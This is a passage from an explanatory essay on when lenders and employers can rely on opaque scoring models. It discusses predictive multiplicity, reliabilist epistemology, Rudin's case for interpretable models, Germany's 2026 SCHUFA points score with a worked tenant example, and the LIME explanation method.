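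Models usually disagree less often than the limit allows. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which deals with medical data, explains that independently trained models typically disagree about as often as they are wrong. Two 90% accurate models would then disagree about roughly 100 people in 1,000. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the problem may be far less severe than worst-case figures suggest, because many different models can make largely the same predictions. However, *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) found that researchers underestimate disagreement when they vary only the random seed and keep the inputs and other settings the same.

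In *Mitigating the Multiplicity Burden*, a study of credit, Cavus (2026) trained 20 models on each of nine public datasets and compared those that performed within 5% of the best. The models disagreed more about people with the rarer outcome, which in credit data is usually default. Calibration, which adjusts each model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, was associated with less disagreement. One likely reason is that two models may rank applicants similarly but use their scales differently, so a shared cut-off of 0.80 means something different for each.

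Figures for hiring are harder to interpret. In the tests for *AutoScreen-FW*, three language models disagreed in their final judgments on 39% of résumés. But nobody showed that the three were equally accurate, so some of the disagreement may be due to one model being less accurate. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* identifies the underlying problem as a shortage of résumés with a known correct ranking.

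A decision-maker can reduce the role of luck by averaging many near-best models, so that no single model determines the outcome. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) presents a related method, which adjusts the models that disagree most and gives up some accuracy to increase agreement.

Another option is to refer disputed cases to a person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes telling decision-makers which individuals get conflicting predictions. The workload could be heavy, though. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that if a model had to abstain whenever a near-best alternative gave a different prediction, its abstention rate would equal the ambiguity. For the defendants' records, that would be 44% of cases.

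These methods address the arbitrary choice between models, but they don't show that any single answer is right. A hundred excellent models could all produce the same estimate of 0.69 for the refused applicant, and she would still more likely than not have repaid. Whether differences between models' estimates would be grounds for reversing her refusal is a separate question.

### When many firms use the same rule

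In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman question whether an arbitrary refusal wrongs anyone. They call a decision arbitrary if the method used to make it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly, as when a profit-seeking lender uses a model that needlessly turns away good payers. This reduces the lender's profits, but the lender has no duty to the applicant to pursue them efficiently. It may wrong her if it promised to use other criteria or refused her because of her race, but then the wrong lies in the broken promise or the discrimination.

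Creel and Hellman think scale changes this. Suppose a model's training data contain a handful of borrowers from one college who, by coincidence, all defaulted. The model learns to give lower scores to everyone from that college. A graduate turned down by one lender using the model can go to another, but if most lenders use it, or train their own models on the same data, she may not get a loan anywhere. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of so many opportunities needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide. Even a rule that serves the lenders well may not justify that exclusion.

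Their remedy is to choose at random, for each decision, among several models that perform about equally well. The same person would then be less likely to be rejected everywhere. How much this helps depends on how varied the models are. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) examined a healthcare programme with room for 10% of patients when 19% qualified. About 18% of the qualified patients were rejected by every model when the models used different sets of facts about patients, compared with 51% when the models differed only in the order of their training data.

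The pymetrics records offer some evidence of repeated rejection. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied for four jobs failed the screening for all four, and 4% of those who applied for ten failed all ten. The models rejected about 42% of applications on average. At that rate, if each rejection were independent, about 3% of people would fail all four screenings, and almost nobody would fail all ten. The researchers also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce when they used each job's actual rejection rate.

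It is less clear that this repetition was arbitrary. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality, and good screening models would also tend to reject the same unsuitable people. Pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against several applications.

Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics records with an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, repeated rejections were as common as chance would predict. But the experimenters had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so employers had little real difference in quality to agree about. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repetition in the pymetrics records came from employers sharing a vendor.

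*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes a different objection. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, sharing an algorithm changes who ends up without a job, but not how many people do. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm, because the people ranked above her may already have taken jobs.

This objection works best where firms rank candidates and hire from the top. It is weaker for a fixed cut-off, because a person who scores below 0.80 on a shared credit model fails at every lender with that cut-off, no matter how many other people have already received loans.

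### From a gap in the evidence to a case for interpretability

These premises show that the usual evidence about outcomes is incomplete. To conclude that a lender should use a model it can interpret, one must also assume that knowing how the model works supplies what that evidence leaves out.

This is plausible for hidden shortcuts, because anyone who read a formula with a penalty for applying at a branch would notice the penalty without having to guess which test to run. It is only partly true for new applicants, because a reader can work out the formula's result for them but not whether they will repay.

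Being able to read a formula doesn't reveal unseen outcomes. The invented lender's formula can be read in a minute, but the lender's share of correct decisions could still be anywhere between 57% and 97%. Readability doesn't remove multiplicity either, since Marx and colleagues measured their 17% and 44% on linear models, the same family as the points table. People who defend relying on well-tested systems can also point out that wider tests, monitoring and random approvals narrow the gap by providing more evidence about outcomes.

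## The case for relying on a tested system that no one understands

People who defend opaque models start from cases like that of a woman who recognises her brother across a crowded station. She can't list the features she went by, but few people would say she has no right to be sure. These defenders can accept that a lender's usual tests are incomplete, but they think the lender should then test more. In their view, a system that passes good enough tests deserves to be relied on, whether or not anyone can follow its steps.

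### Process reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the theory behind this view, process reliabilism, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. The woman's belief that the man is her brother is justified because human eyesight is usually right about familiar faces at that distance. If she believed it through wishful thinking, her belief would be unjustified even if it were true.

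A process can be reliable even if it sometimes fails, but a single success doesn't make it reliable. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine, in which a good cup is more likely to be followed by another if it came from a reliable machine than if an unreliable one produced it by luck.

In lending, whether a process is reliable depends on which belief it is supposed to justify. Suppose the invented lender's probabilities are accurate. A loan officer can then reliably conclude that the refused applicant has a 69% chance of repaying, but not that she will default, because that conclusion would be wrong for 69 of every 100 people with her score.

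Critics object that a process can be reliable without the believer having any reason to think so. In *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his power. One day Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour thought it irrational of him to believe it. A lender that bought an untested model that happened to be excellent would be in Norman's position.

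### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations, such as those used to study epidemics. A simulation can have so many steps that no human could check them all, even with full access to the code. If justification required someone to check every step, nobody would be justified in believing the results of such a simulation. Durán and Formanek conclude that evidence that a simulation is reliable has to come from outside it.

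Durán and Formanek's theory, computational reliabilism, holds that a belief about a simulation's results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. To deal with cases like Norman's, they also require anyone who claims that a method is reliable to give reasons. The checks behind those reasons must be reliable too, which creates a chain of justification, and they admit that they can't say where it ends. They name four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of use, and expert knowledge.

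Verification means checking that the software correctly carries out the intended mathematics. Suppose someone at the invented lender enters income in single units instead of thousands. The applicant's 40 becomes 40,000, her income adds 1,200 to z instead of 1.2, and the lender approves almost everyone who has a job. Verification should catch this, and it is process evidence because the checker examines the code and the inputs. It is less helpful for a trained model. A checker can confirm that the software adds up 800 trees correctly, but can't check the trees against the intended rule because nobody has written one down.

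Validation provides outcome evidence by comparing a model's predictions with what happens, for example by checking whether about 69 of every 100 borrowers with a score of 0.69 repay. It also includes estimating how accurate the model will be in the conditions where people will use it, a step that is easy to neglect.

In a robustness analysis, researchers build several models with different structures and see whether they give the same result. They then look for the shared structure that produces it. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that divided the map into areas linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The second predicted that it would affect 5% to 10% more of the population, which the researchers traced to its simpler assumptions about who meets whom. Tracing that difference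 is process evidence because, unlike comparing the results, it required looking inside the simulations.

A lender could do something similar with a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient-boosting model. If all three reject the applicant, the decision is not a quirk of one model. But all three probably learned from the same loan records, so they may make the same mistake.

A technique's history of use is its record of successes and failures. Logistic regression has decades of it in credit scoring. This is outcome evidence, though mostly about the type of method rather than one lender's model. Durán and Formanek warn against moving a method with a good record in one field to a completely different one. For example, a language model's success at summarising reports is weak evidence that it can pick good nurses.

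Experts choose a model's assumptions and judge whether its results are believable. A credit analyst judges the process when she says that missed payments are worth counting, and the outcomes when she says that a 5% default rate looks about right. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic, and consider verification and validation stronger. They give experts more weight in fields such as climate science, where data for validation are scarce. Such data are also scarce in hiring, so an employer that uses a screening tool may be relying more on the vendor's experts than on measured results.

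Under computational reliabilism, trust in a system rests on more than its results. Verification and part of robustness analysis require someone to look inside the system, and experts often do so as well. But its proponents deny that anyone must be able to follow every step from an applicant's file to her result.

Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* (2025), which refers more broadly to "reliability indicators". These can come from formal methods, performance measures, experts' skills or the practices of a research community. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies the theory to people and AI systems working together. It adds another indicator, complementarity, the ability of a person and a system to do better together than either does alone.

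The same paper treats reliability as a "defeasible" reason to act on a result, meaning that further evidence can defeat it. If the missed payment on the applicant's record belongs to someone else, the model's good track record no longer supports refusing her. A lender that relies on such a reason needs a way to discover such errors.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors treated pain with aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still uncertain why it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. Medical researchers often discover that a treatment works long before they discover why, and he thinks the evidence that it works is often sounder than the theory explaining it.

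Trusting plausible explanations has also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more breast tissue would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this belief was false. London concludes that where people know little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can lead to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

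One apparent counterexample is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have put patients with asthma in danger. London replies that the model correctly predicted the risk of death under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different question. He wants rules that limit each model to the tasks it has passed tests for, much as regulators approve drugs for particular conditions.

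A lender could make the same mistake. Suppose it has always made monthly reminder calls to borrowers who have missed payments. These borrowers may repay unusually well as a result, and a model trained on their records would treat missed payments as harmless. The model would be accurate until the lender trusted it and stopped calling.

London's argument is weaker when applied to lending because a lender records only what happens to the people it approves. In a randomised drug trial, researchers give some patients the drug and others a placebo or the standard treatment, then record what happens to both groups. The lender's evidence is like that of a trial in which the researchers lost touch with everyone who didn't get the drug. If the lender approves a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, its evidence is much more like that of a real trial, and London's argument is stronger.

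Doctors and patients also usually want the same thing. When a drug fails, it harms the person the doctor was trying to help, so the doctor has a reason to notice. A lender has less reason to notice when it wrongly refuses someone, because most of the harm falls on the applicant, whom it wasn't trying to help.

Another objection is that testing a model alone doesn't show how well people will decide when they use it. A doctor might ignore a correct warning that she doesn't understand, so a less accurate but clearer model could lead to better treatment. This is a reason to test the doctor and the model together. London asks for trials that compare a system with standard care and measure the effect on patients.

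### Running a model instead of reading it

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Like Jacovi and colleagues, Shen asks whether a model can be trusted to keep a particular contract. Shen then distinguishes four levels of access to a model:

- At level 0, a person doesn't know the model exists.
- At level 1, she knows about it but has only a limited ability to run it.
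- At level 2, she can run it on any data she likes but can't see inside.
- At level 3, she can also see inside and understand how it reaches its answers.

A model's behaviour determines whether it keeps its contract, and someone with level 2 access can observe that behaviour on any case she chooses. Shen concludes that level 2 access is enough to judge whether the model deserves trust, and that interpretability is therefore unnecessary. Doctors, for example, trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

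Shen argues that interpretability is not sufficient by imagining someone who can read a model but can't run it. This person might be able to assess a very simple model, but could easily miss something in a complicated one. Software engineers test their programs as well as reading the code for the same reason. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users that there might be bugs in code he had only proved correct, not tried.

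Shen's argument works well for contracts that concern only the model's behaviour. Suppose a lender promises not to penalise people for applying at a branch. A tester can check this without reading the model, by changing only "branch" to "online" in an application and seeing whether the score changes.

It works less well for a promise to make correct decisions. An analyst could run the invented lender's model on the refused applicant a thousand times and get 0.69 every time, without learning whether she would have repaid. Level 2 access shows what the model does, but judging whether its decision was correct also requires facts about the world.

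Being able to test any case also doesn't mean being able to test every case. Just 30 yes-or-no facts about each applicant allow more than a billion possible applications, and the number of possible résumés has no practical limit. Shen accepts that testing can take enormous effort, and that interpretability can reduce the amount of data needed and help when nobody has fully specified the contract. For example, a reader would notice the branch penalty even if the lender had promised nothing about branches.

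Most applicants have level 0 or level 1 access, so someone else has to do any testing. Shen treats being judged by another person's model as a harder problem, because it also involves trust in that person. Shen compares this to nuclear weapons, where one country can be confident that another's weapons work without trusting how that country will use them. Similarly, an applicant might accept that a model serves the lender well and still not trust the lender.

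### Human decision-makers are opaque too

If the invented lender abandoned its model, a loan officer would decide instead, and nobody can follow every step in a loan officer's brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque models hold them to a standard that people don't meet. They quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to favour a well-dressed applicant than an unshaven one. The loan officer may not realise that appearance influenced her and, if asked, may sincerely give a reason that she made up afterwards.

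Zerilli and colleagues also describe what people normally accept as an explanation. If Mary stays at home on Saturday, it is enough to say that she is saving for a house, without describing what her brain cells did. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they call this an explanation from the "intentional stance", which describes behaviour in terms of beliefs and aims. They think a model's decisions should be explained at a similar level, for example by stating which facts counted most.

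This argument supports equal standards, but it doesn't show that testing alone is enough. Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation. They think the stakes should determine how strict the checks are, whether a person or a machine decides. They want regular performance audits for high-stakes decisions, but think a certificate issued in advance may be enough for something like a film recommendation. They also accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

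The argument for accepting an opaque model is strongest when the model is more accurate than the person it replaces. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, made this point in a report on research defending such models, and named hiring as one of the fields where a claim of greater accuracy needs clear evidence. An employer that never sees how rejected applicants would have performed will struggle to provide that evidence for either its software or its recruiters.

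In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that models may be no less transparent than people but argues that they are opaque in different ways. Human minds evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so people know roughly what mistakes to expect from one another. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. A biased loan officer will probably be biased in familiar ways, while a model may produce new forms of discrimination and obscure them.

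Hill's argument seems right about strange errors, since a recruiter is unlikely to reject someone because of a source tag in the corner of a photograph. But Hill offers no measurements showing that human decision-makers are as uniform as the argument requires, and two recruiters can easily disagree about the same résumé.

Engineers can also open up and redesign a model, which nobody can do with a loan officer's brain. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, killing 189 people, investigators needed to know that the design allowed one faulty sensor to make the control software push the nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high would not have helped much. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, still holds that an explanation from the intentional stance, which describes a system in terms of beliefs and goals, is often enough to judge whether an automated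 decision is justified, but accepts that some cases call for a deeper one.

People can also answer questions and face punishment. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people are punished because their motives can lead them astray, and machines have no such motives. But questioning also lets people challenge a decision. Suppose a loan officer says he refused an applicant because of a missed payment. Even if he made up the reason afterwards, the applicant can show that the payment wasn't hers, and his manager can ask whether he treats other people with missed payments the same way. At the invented lender, an objection can change the decision only if it concerns one of the formula's three inputs.

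The lender can still provide a person who hears objections and can change the result, and it remains responsible for what its model does. Whether that is enough depends partly on what decision-makers owe the people they judge. Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe them a duty of consideration, which using an opaque system can violate.

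### Reliability depends on the group

A process is reliable only for certain cases in certain conditions. Shen gives the example of early medical models that did well on patients from one hospital, which led people to conclude wrongly that the models would do well at another.

The same problem arises within a single lender. Suppose its model is right about 900 of 1,000 people, including 850 of the 900 with long credit histories but only 50 of the 100 with short ones. The model is right 90% of the time for all applicants, but 50% of the time for applicants with short histories. The second figure seems more relevant to an applicant with a short history, but she also belongs to still smaller groups, such as people with short histories who rent their homes and recently changed jobs. The smallest group contains only her, and the model's accuracy for that group is either 0% or 100%. Philosophers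 call the difficulty of choosing the right group the reference class problem.

Dividing applicants into smaller groups also weakens the evidence for each group. With 100 people, the measured 50% could easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low, and with ten people the margin would be about 30 points. A lender can choose the groups before the test, publish the result for each and avoid using the model where the result is poor or there are too few cases. This is close to London's proposal to approve models only for specific tasks.

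### Where the case is strong and where it is weak

The case for relying on a tested system without understanding it is strong when the decision-maker can check the answers for everyone, including the people it rejects, and when new cases resemble the tested ones. For example, a lender might use software to read applicants' incomes from their payslips. A clerk can compare any reading with the payslip, so the lender can measure the error rate for approved and refused applicants alike. Nobody needs to know how the software recognises the digits. The case is also strong when a lender wants to forecast how many of its approved loans will default in a steady economy, because the forecast only has to be accurate on average and the lender will see which of those loans default.

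Refusals by an established lender are harder to defend on this basis. If the lender regularly approves a random sample of the people its model would refuse, and reports the results by group, it has good evidence for its policy as a whole. It has less evidence about any one applicant, especially if equally accurate models make different predictions about her. Without the random sample, even the evidence for the policy is weak.

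The case is weakest for new loan products and for models that rank job applicants by predicted performance. Suppose an employer uses a language model to choose five people from 400 applicants. A year later the employer has only five results, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. Even if all five are doing well, that is little evidence the model chose well. If 80% of the applicants could have done the job, picking five names at random would have produced five good employees about a third of the time.

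## Models simple enough to read

A lender or employer that can't test an opaque model well enough can instead use a rule that people can follow. The invented lender's points table is a simple example. Analysts can also build interpretable models that fit the data more closely than the table does.

### How analysts build them

To make a points table, an analyst usually divides each input into bands and estimates a weight for each band. Suppose borrowers who use less than 30% of their credit limit get a weight of 0, those who use 30% to 70% get −0.617, and those who use more get −1.483. The analyst then multiplies these weights by 50 and rounds them to 0, −31 and −74 points. Rounding can make the table less accurate, so some methods search for the best whole-number points from the start.

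A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a clerk checks in order, stopping at the first one that applies. For example, a lender might refuse anyone with three or more missed payments, then refuse anyone who uses over 90% of her credit limit, and approve everyone else. To keep the list short, or "sparse", software can look for the list that minimises

error rate + 0.01 × number of rules

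With this penalty, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 10 decisions in every 1,000.

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

z = starting value + f₁(income) + f₂(share of limit used) + f₃(missed payments)

The curves in the invented lender's formula are straight lines. A curve that can bend might show that extra income matters a lot below 30,000 and hardly at all above 60,000. The reader then studies three graphs instead of three weights. A points table with bands is an additive model whose curves are steps.

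Unlike an ensemble of trees, an additive model can't make a missed payment count for more when the borrower is close to her credit limit. An analyst can add a term for a pair of inputs, but each added term gives the reader more to keep in mind.

### What a reader can check

A reader can see which inputs a simple model uses, whether each one raises or lowers the score, and by how much. An applicant can recalculate her score from her own data, which may reveal a mistake in her record, and work out what would have changed the result.

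*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers discovered the asthma problem in pneumonia prediction by reading a model. In the 1990s, a neural network predicted deaths more accurately than the readable models did, but a rule-based model trained on the same data contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't tell what other misleading patterns it had learned.

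People who can read a model don't always notice its mistakes, though. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at spotting its large errors, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

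A small weight is weak evidence that an input is unrelated to repayment. If people who miss payments also tend to use most of their credit limit, an analyst can move weight from one of these inputs to the other with little effect on the predictions.

### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She mainly criticizes post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it matches the model's output for 90% of applicants, one applicant in ten gets an explanation that doesn't fit her result. The other nine may still get the wrong reasons, because the explanation can reach the same result using different inputs from those the model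 used.

Rudin also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts such as income or missed payments. Part of her reasoning is that when a dataset allows many models of nearly equal accuracy (predictive multiplicity), there is a good chance that one of them is simple. She adds that analysts who can read a model find and fix problems in their data, which improves the next version of the model.

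One of Rudin's examples is a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that the list was about as accurate on Florida records as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some American courts use and that can draw on more than a hundred facts. Anyone can see that the list treats young men more harshly than young women, and object to that.

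She proposes that nobody use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

The argument from multiplicity gives a reason to look for a good simple model but doesn't guarantee that one exists, because all the good models for a dataset could be complicated. Searching for one also takes computing time and skill.

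The ICO found employers already using "kill questions", which amount to a short rule list. But employers can't apply a points table to a résumé until someone turns the text into facts such as years of experience. If a language model does this, part of the process is still opaque, although a recruiter can check each extracted fact against the résumé.

### How much accuracy a lender gives up

The usual measure in credit scoring is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a model gives a better score to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid than to a randomly chosen one who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

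In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network had 0.792. Given 100 pairs, each with one good payer and one defaulter, the neural network would rank about six more pairs correctly than logistic regression. These figures are preliminary because they come from the preprint, but the journal *Risks* has since published a peer-reviewed version.

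Other evidence is mixed. *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets and found that several, including random forests, did better than logistic regression. But in a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin's team submitted a readable additive model for home-equity loans and reported that it was about as accurate as opaque ones.

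Some readable models are more accurate than logistic regression, and one that can fit curved relationships might close part of the gap that Alcarva found. The figures also cannot cover refused applicants. Choosing a readable model probably lowers AUC by between almost nothing and a few points, and a lender can estimate the loss by training both kinds of model on its own records. A less accurate model can harm applicants too, by wrongly refusing more of them.

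The same study shows that a readable model isn't necessarily fair. The logistic regression used no sensitive attributes, yet Alcarva found a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised group, below the US regulators' threshold of 0.8. The neural network's ratio was worse, at 0.58. But a training method designed to reduce group differences raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, both better than the unadjusted logistic regression's.

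### The new SCHUFA score

On 17 March 2026 the German credit bureau SCHUFA introduced a readable score nationwide. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people and, according to BIIA (2025), belongs mainly to German banks. The new score uses twelve criteria instead of about 250 data points, as BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* explains. SCHUFA awards points for each criterion and adds them up to a total between 100 and 999. Consumers and companies see the same score. The change followed a 2023 judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union that extended the rules on automated decisions to such scores.

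The older scores were hard to read partly because SCHUFA kept the details secret. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, reports that an earlier version was a logistic regression, the same type of model as the invented lender's. But SCHUFA describes the inputs to its old industry scores only in broad categories, such as previous defaults and use of credit.

SCHUFA now says people can calculate their score from their own data without knowing statistics. A hypothetical tenant might have always paid her bills, lived at the same address for 15 years, had a current account with an overdraft for 10, and never had a credit card or a loan.

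| Criterion | Possible points | Her record | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | None | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | One | 99 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 15 years | 75 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | No card | 24 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 10 years | 49 |
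| Property loan or guarantee for one | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| Status of instalment loans | 0–19 | Never had one | 9 |
| **Subtotal** | | | **675** |

Three criteria remain: the age of her newest credit line, the number of instalment loans she has taken out in the past year, and the longest remaining term on any loan. Expatica, a website for people living abroad, gives their maximums as 36, 66 and 61 points. These figures are second-hand, but together with SCHUFA's own nine maximums they add up to 999. If the tenant gets full marks on all three, her score is 838, which is above the 776 that Expatica gives as the start of the top class.

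Now suppose she moves house. SCHUFA gives no points for the first seven months at an address, so her score falls by 75 to 763, and she drops out of the top class. She then changes banks to save on fees. SCHUFA counts an inquiry and a new account within 28 days as one event, which lowers her points for that criterion from 117 to 82. If her closed account no longer counts, the new account becomes her oldest bank contract, and SCHUFA gives no points for that in the first three months. Her score is then 679 at most, though she still has no debts and has paid every bill on time.

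### Can people read the rule?

The tenant can use the rule to predict how moving house would affect her score. If her record wrongly included a default that she had just settled, she could see that it lowered her score by 164 points. She would also have grounds to challenge it, because SCHUFA accepts reports of undisputed unpaid bills only after at least two written reminders. If a default is still unpaid, SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score and tells the company asking only that a default exists.

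She still can't read the lender's whole decision, in which the SCHUFA score is only one input, and her bank may not use the new score yet. The lawyer Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that about a quarter of the companies using SCHUFA's industry scores had switched by March 2026, and the old scores will remain available until the end of 2028. Until then, an applicant may see a score of 838 while her bank uses a different one that she can't calculate.

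People also need to know what is on their record. In *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, the German consumer federation vzbv says credit bureaus should be required to notify people when a company reports a default.

### Does it predict repayment?

According to Huertas, SCHUFA says that the new score still predicts with high accuracy and that tests by its corporate customers confirm this. Huertas gives no figures, and no independent review seems to be public. He warns that using far fewer criteria may reduce predictive power, and advises firms to check whether they need more data.

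SCHUFA has also said that 83% of people stay in the same score class under the new score, while 9% move up and 8% move down. This suggests the old and new scores sort most people similarly, but both could make the same mistakes. Comparing their AUCs on the same borrowers would give much better evidence of accuracy. Banks need their supervisor's approval before they switch, so someone outside SCHUFA may well see such figures, but the people SCHUFA scores can't.

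### Are the criteria defensible?

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published on 18 June, describes complaints that consumer advice centres received between March and May. Several people said their score had fallen although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. One called the drop "neither transparent nor justified". Others had asked SCHUFA for an explanation and received only general information, or no answer. The advice centres had selected especially striking cases, and vzbv says that nobody can infer from them how common such problems are.

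If a person's score fell but their finances didn't change, that isn't necessarily an error, because SCHUFA had changed the scoring rule. If its 8% figure applies to everyone on its files, about 5.4 million people moved down a class. They can look up their points under the new rule but can't see how the old one worked, so they can't tell what caused the drop. In that respect, the complaint about transparency is fair, even though SCHUFA has published the new points.

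The published points do make some other complaints easier to understand. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts objected to his score of 695. None of the twelve criteria measures income or savings, so his money couldn't have raised it. Someone else wanted to correct their recorded time at an address, a criterion worth up to 94 points, and SCHUFA asked for a registration certificate that costs money.

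Many of the complaints in the vzbv paper concern what SCHUFA counts. People objected to losing points for moving house, for switching to cheaper providers, and for credit checks that companies decide to run. A 22-year-old thought the score treated normal features of being young as risks. Biallo (2026), a consumer finance guide, reports SCHUFA's statement that age is not a criterion. But a 22-year-old who got a first overdraft and credit card at 18 would get at most 23 of 69 points for the account and 59 of 81 for the card, a total of at least 68 points fewer than someone with the longest histories.

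Some of the points also reward borrowing. SCHUFA gives 19 points to someone who has repaid an instalment loan and 9 to someone who has never had one. It adds 55 points for a property loan, partly because banks check those borrowers especially carefully. But it gives 24 points to people without a credit card and none to people whose oldest card is less than six months old.

SCHUFA has changed some of what people disliked. It says inquiries now make up about 20% of the score, down from 40% in its previous score for banks. This is consistent with the published points, where the two inquiry criteria account for 216 of 999, or 22%. SCHUFA also advises people to choose products they can keep for the long term, which is less helpful to someone who has found a cheaper bank account.

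SCHUFA counts time at an address because, according to its data, people who have moved recently are more likely to get into payment difficulties. If the data are sound, that justifies using the criterion to predict defaults, but it doesn't answer the person in the vzbv paper who asked what their home had to do with their finances. The tenant lost 75 points by moving, and whether a lender should hold the move against her depends on more than how well it predicts default.

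## Explanations computed after the decision

SCHUFA can publish its points because its scoring rule consists of them. A lender that uses 800 decision trees has no comparably short rule to publish. To give a refused applicant reasons, it usually runs a separate method on the model after the decision, and well-known examples are LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations. All three can work without access to the model's internals, by feeding it altered applications and comparing the outputs.

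A post-hoc explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes what produced the output. An applicant who sees only the explanation can't tell whether it is faithful.

### LIME: a simple model near one applicant

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply for people who closely resemble one applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) on this idea. To explain a refusal, the software makes thousands of altered copies of the application and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. This simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and its weights serve as the explanation.

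In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and L measures how badly the two models match near the applicant:

L = sum over all copies of π(copy) × (f(copy) − g(copy))²

The weight π is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a copy's distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ counts 0.37 times as much as an exact copy, and one at 2σ counts 0.02 times as much.

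Ribeiro and his co-authors tried LIME on a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The program correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. But LIME showed that, like Clever Hans, the program relied on irrelevant cues, including words unrelated to religion such as "Posting" and "Host". Measuring its accuracy had not revealed this. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

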